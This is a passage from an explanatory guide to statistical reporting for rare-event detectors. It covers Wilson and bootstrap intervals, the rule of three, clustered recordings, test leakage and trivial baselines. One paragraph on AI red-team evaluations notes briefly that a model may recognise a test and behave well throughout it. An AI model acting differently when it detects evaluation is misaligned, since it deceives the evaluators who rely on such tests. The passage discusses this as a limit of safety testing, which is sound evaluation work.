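This moves the middle of the interval slightly towards one half, almost as if the test had two more successes and two more failures. For the running example, it gives 0.53 to 0.67 for recall and 0.35 to 0.46 for precision. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two successes and two failures, then applies the Wald formula. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a little wider and guarantees at least 95% coverage. Anglin finds all three acceptable even with ten cases.

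F1 isn't a simple proportion, so Anglin recommends the bootstrap with one extra example in each cell of the confusion matrix. A shortcut is to start from the Jaccard coefficient, which is a simple proportion, here 120 out of 380. F1 equals 2 × Jaccard / (1 + Jaccard), so converting the two ends of the Jaccard coefficient's Wilson interval gives an interval for F1 of 0.43 to 0.53.

### The rule of three

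Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 null examples. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this limit is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the *rule of three*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

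With 3,000 null examples, the upper limit is 0.1%. If events also make up 0.1% of examples in use and recall is 0.60, precision could be as low as

0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.000999) = 38%

although the test showed a precision of 100%. To be confident of at least 90% precision at that prevalence, an evaluator would need about 45,000 null examples without a false alarm. The rule also works for misses: a detector that finds all 20 events in a test could still have a true recall of about 0.86.

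Medical researchers have used the rule for decades to put an upper bound on the risk of side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 null examples come from night-time recordings, the upper bound for night-time recordings is 1%.

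Checking many things at once raises the limit. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives log(M/0.05)/n as a simple limit that holds for all M categories together. If a detector can raise 20 kinds of alarm and none was false in 3,000 null examples, the limit for the worst kind is 0.2%, twice the limit for a single kind. The limit would be too low if M counted only the kinds that turned out to have no false alarms.

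*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to safety tests in which an AI model gives no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers were 1%, a test of 299 prompts would find none less than 5% of the time, so finding none is good evidence against a rate that high. AdvBench, a common set of 520 prompts, is more than large enough for this purpose. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still pass AdvBench 59% of the time. For much rarer harms, Kaur argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. More prompts also add little if a model recognises the test and behaves well throughout, because the trials are not independent.

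### Neighbouring windows are not independent

The intervals so far treat every window as a separate trial. Neighbouring windows in a recording look much alike, so a detector that misses one window of an event will probably miss the next. Differences between people, places and sensors also make a detector do better or worse across whole recordings.

Suppose the running example consists of ten one-hour recordings, each with 20 event windows and 18 false alarms. The detector finds 18 of the 20 event windows in each of five recordings, but only 6 in each of the other five. Recall is still 120 out of 200, but it now depends heavily on which recordings were in the test.

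The *cluster bootstrap* allows for this by resampling whole recordings:

1. Draw ten recordings at random from the ten in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Add up the four counts over the recordings drawn and calculate the scores.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Recall then ranges from 0.42 to 0.78, instead of 0.53 to 0.67. Precision ranges from 0.32 to 0.46. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) uses this method on 2,000 decisions, five for each of 400 cases. It resamples the cases and keeps each case's five decisions together.

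A formula gives a similar answer. The *design effect* is 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of event windows per recording and ρ is the share of the variation in hits and misses that comes from differences between recordings. Here ρ is about 0.37 and B is 20, so the design effect is about 8, and the 200 event windows carry as much information as about 25 independent ones. Anglin adds a correction for having few groups, which lowers 25 to about 19. Putting 19 into the Wilson formula gives a range for recall of 0.38 to 0.79.

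Intervals that ignore the grouping can be much too narrow. Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a ρ of about 0.11. Intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Cluster bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, especially with fewer than 20 people. A *hierarchical bootstrap*, which resamples people and then texts within each person, did better. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (Saravanan, 2020) tests the same method on simulated nerve-cell activity. For recordings, the second step should draw whole events or long blocks, because drawing single windows would again treat neighbouring windows as independent.

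Collecting more recordings is usually better than collecting longer ones. With 400 texts, a true score of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin's interval is ±4.3 points if each person wrote 10 texts and ±9.3 points if each wrote 50. A single recording, however long, cannot show how much the detector's performance varies between recordings.

### Keeping the test separate

A confidence interval accounts only for the chance selection of test cases. If the test data influenced the detector and made its score too high, the interval doesn't correct for that.

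This often happens when an engineer splits windows at random between training and testing. If 80% of the windows go to training, 96% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so the detector has already trained on something very similar to almost every test example. Each recording should go entirely to training or entirely to testing, and recordings of the same person or machine should stay together. Anglin allows an exception when people will only ever use the detector on the individuals in the data, because learning their peculiarities is then legitimate.

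The threshold needs its own data too. Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on the test set partly selects for luck, like reporting the best of several runs. Collot and colleagues therefore call for labelled data to set a judge's threshold, in addition to the data used to score the judge. When there are few events, an engineer can set the threshold on some of the training recordings and keep all the test recordings for the final score.

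### When a model and a trivial rule are too close to separate

*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a test made up of 253 questions that investors asked Japanese companies and the companies' answers. A model has to place each answer on a five-step scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. The correct label is "weak commitment" for 139 of the 253 answers, so always choosing it gives an accuracy of 0.549.

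| System | Accuracy | 95% interval | Macro-F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.617 | 0.557–0.676 | 0.511 | 0.354–0.639 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.561 | 0.498–0.621 | 0.389 | 0.288–0.483 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.553 | 0.494–0.617 | 0.372 | 0.302–0.443 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.542 | 0.478–0.601 | 0.361 | 0.266–0.464 |
| Always "weak commitment" | 0.549 | | 0.142 | |

With 253 items, an accuracy of 0.56 has a confidence interval of about ±6 points, which is too wide to distinguish it from the trivial rule's 0.549. The intervals for three of the four models include 0.549, and Claude's barely excludes it. Narrowing the interval to ±1.1 points, the gap between 0.56 and 0.549, would take about 7,800 items.

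The models are still much better than the trivial rule at recognising the less common answers, and macro-F1 shows this clearly even with 253 items. A larger test would help, and so would a score on which the trivial rule does badly.

The models are also hard to rank. Claude's lead of 7.5 points over Qwen has an interval from 2.0 to 13.4 points. Chang and colleagues compared six pairs of models and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found no reliable difference in accuracy within any pair.

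Chang and colleagues excluded two other scores from their main rankings. They excluded accuracy on the worst class because the rarest class has two examples, so its accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The other score gave credit for answers within one step of the right label. They report that the trivial rule gets about 0.91 on this score, but their class counts give 240 out of 253, or 0.95, which makes the score an even weaker test of skill.

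The labeling instructions add uncertainty beyond that from sampling. When instructed to judge the literal meaning instead of the intent behind it, the models changed between 17% and 30% of their labels. The dataset's description page also still gave its size as 94 examples, so a report should state which version of the data it used and how many examples that version contained.

### A reporting template

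The template below is filled in for the running example, using the ten recordings described above. The prevalence in use, the threshold rule and the number of runs are invented for illustration.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Test data | 10,000 windows of 3.6 seconds, from ten one-hour recordings not used in training |
| Four counts | 120 true positives, 180 false positives, 80 false negatives, 9,620 true negatives |
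| Prevalence in the test | 2.0% (200 event windows in 20 episodes) |
| Prevalence expected in use | 1%, where precision would be about 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) |
| Precision | 0.40 (0.32–0.46) |
| F1 | 0.48 (0.36–0.58) |
| How the intervals were calculated | Resampling whole recordings |
| Always-null predictor | Accuracy 98.0%, against the detector's 97.4%; F1 of 0 |
| Always-event predictor | F1 of 0.039 |
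| Rate-matched random predictor | Precision 0.02, recall 0.03, F1 of 0.024 |
| Repeating the last true label | F1 of 0.90, but needs labels at once |
| False alarms | 18 windows an hour |
| Threshold | Highest F1 on separate recordings, fixed before the test |
| Runs | One training run; no other version scored on the test |

The four counts matter most, because a reader can calculate most of the other scores from them, including precision at a different prevalence. To calculate the intervals, a reader also needs the counts for each recording, which a short file with one row per recording would provide.

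Much of this agrees with *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guideline for medical and biological image analysis. Through five workshops and nine surveys, 73 experts worked to agree on how to choose scores for a given problem. In the final vote, at most 7% disagreed with any part. The guideline rests mainly on this agreement because nobody can measure which set of scores is best.

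It recommends confidence intervals for small test sets, and the full confusion matrix whenever a detector makes yes-or-no decisions. It also recommends checking whether prevalence in the test set matches prevalence in the population of interest. Training and testing can give different results each time, so it advises several runs, and the single run in the template does not meet that standard. It advises against reporting more decimal places than the reference labels justify.

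The template and the guideline differ on how to combine results. Because pixels in the same image are highly correlated, Maier-Hein and colleagues calculate segmentation scores for each image and then average them. Averaging by recording in the running example would give a precision of 0.375 instead of 0.40. When events are rare, many recordings contain no events or no alarms, which leaves some scores undefined. The template therefore adds up the counts across recordings before calculating scores, and accounts for the correlation when calculating intervals. It also includes trivial predictors, which are missing from the guideline's recommendations for applying scores.

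### Warning signs in other people's results

- The report gives accuracy but not prevalence or the score for never reporting an event.
- Half the test examples contain events, and the report quotes precision as if the same would hold in use.
- The report gives the number of frames but not the number of events, alarms or recordings.
- The intervals are very narrow, although the data come from only a few people or places.
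- The authors split frames at random between training and testing.
- The authors chose the "best" threshold on the test data, or don't say how they chose it.
- The report describes a false positive rate of 0% without saying how many null examples the test contained.
- One detector's lead over another is smaller than the uncertainty in the difference.
- A single alarm earns credit for a long event, and the report gives no score for random alarms under the same rule.
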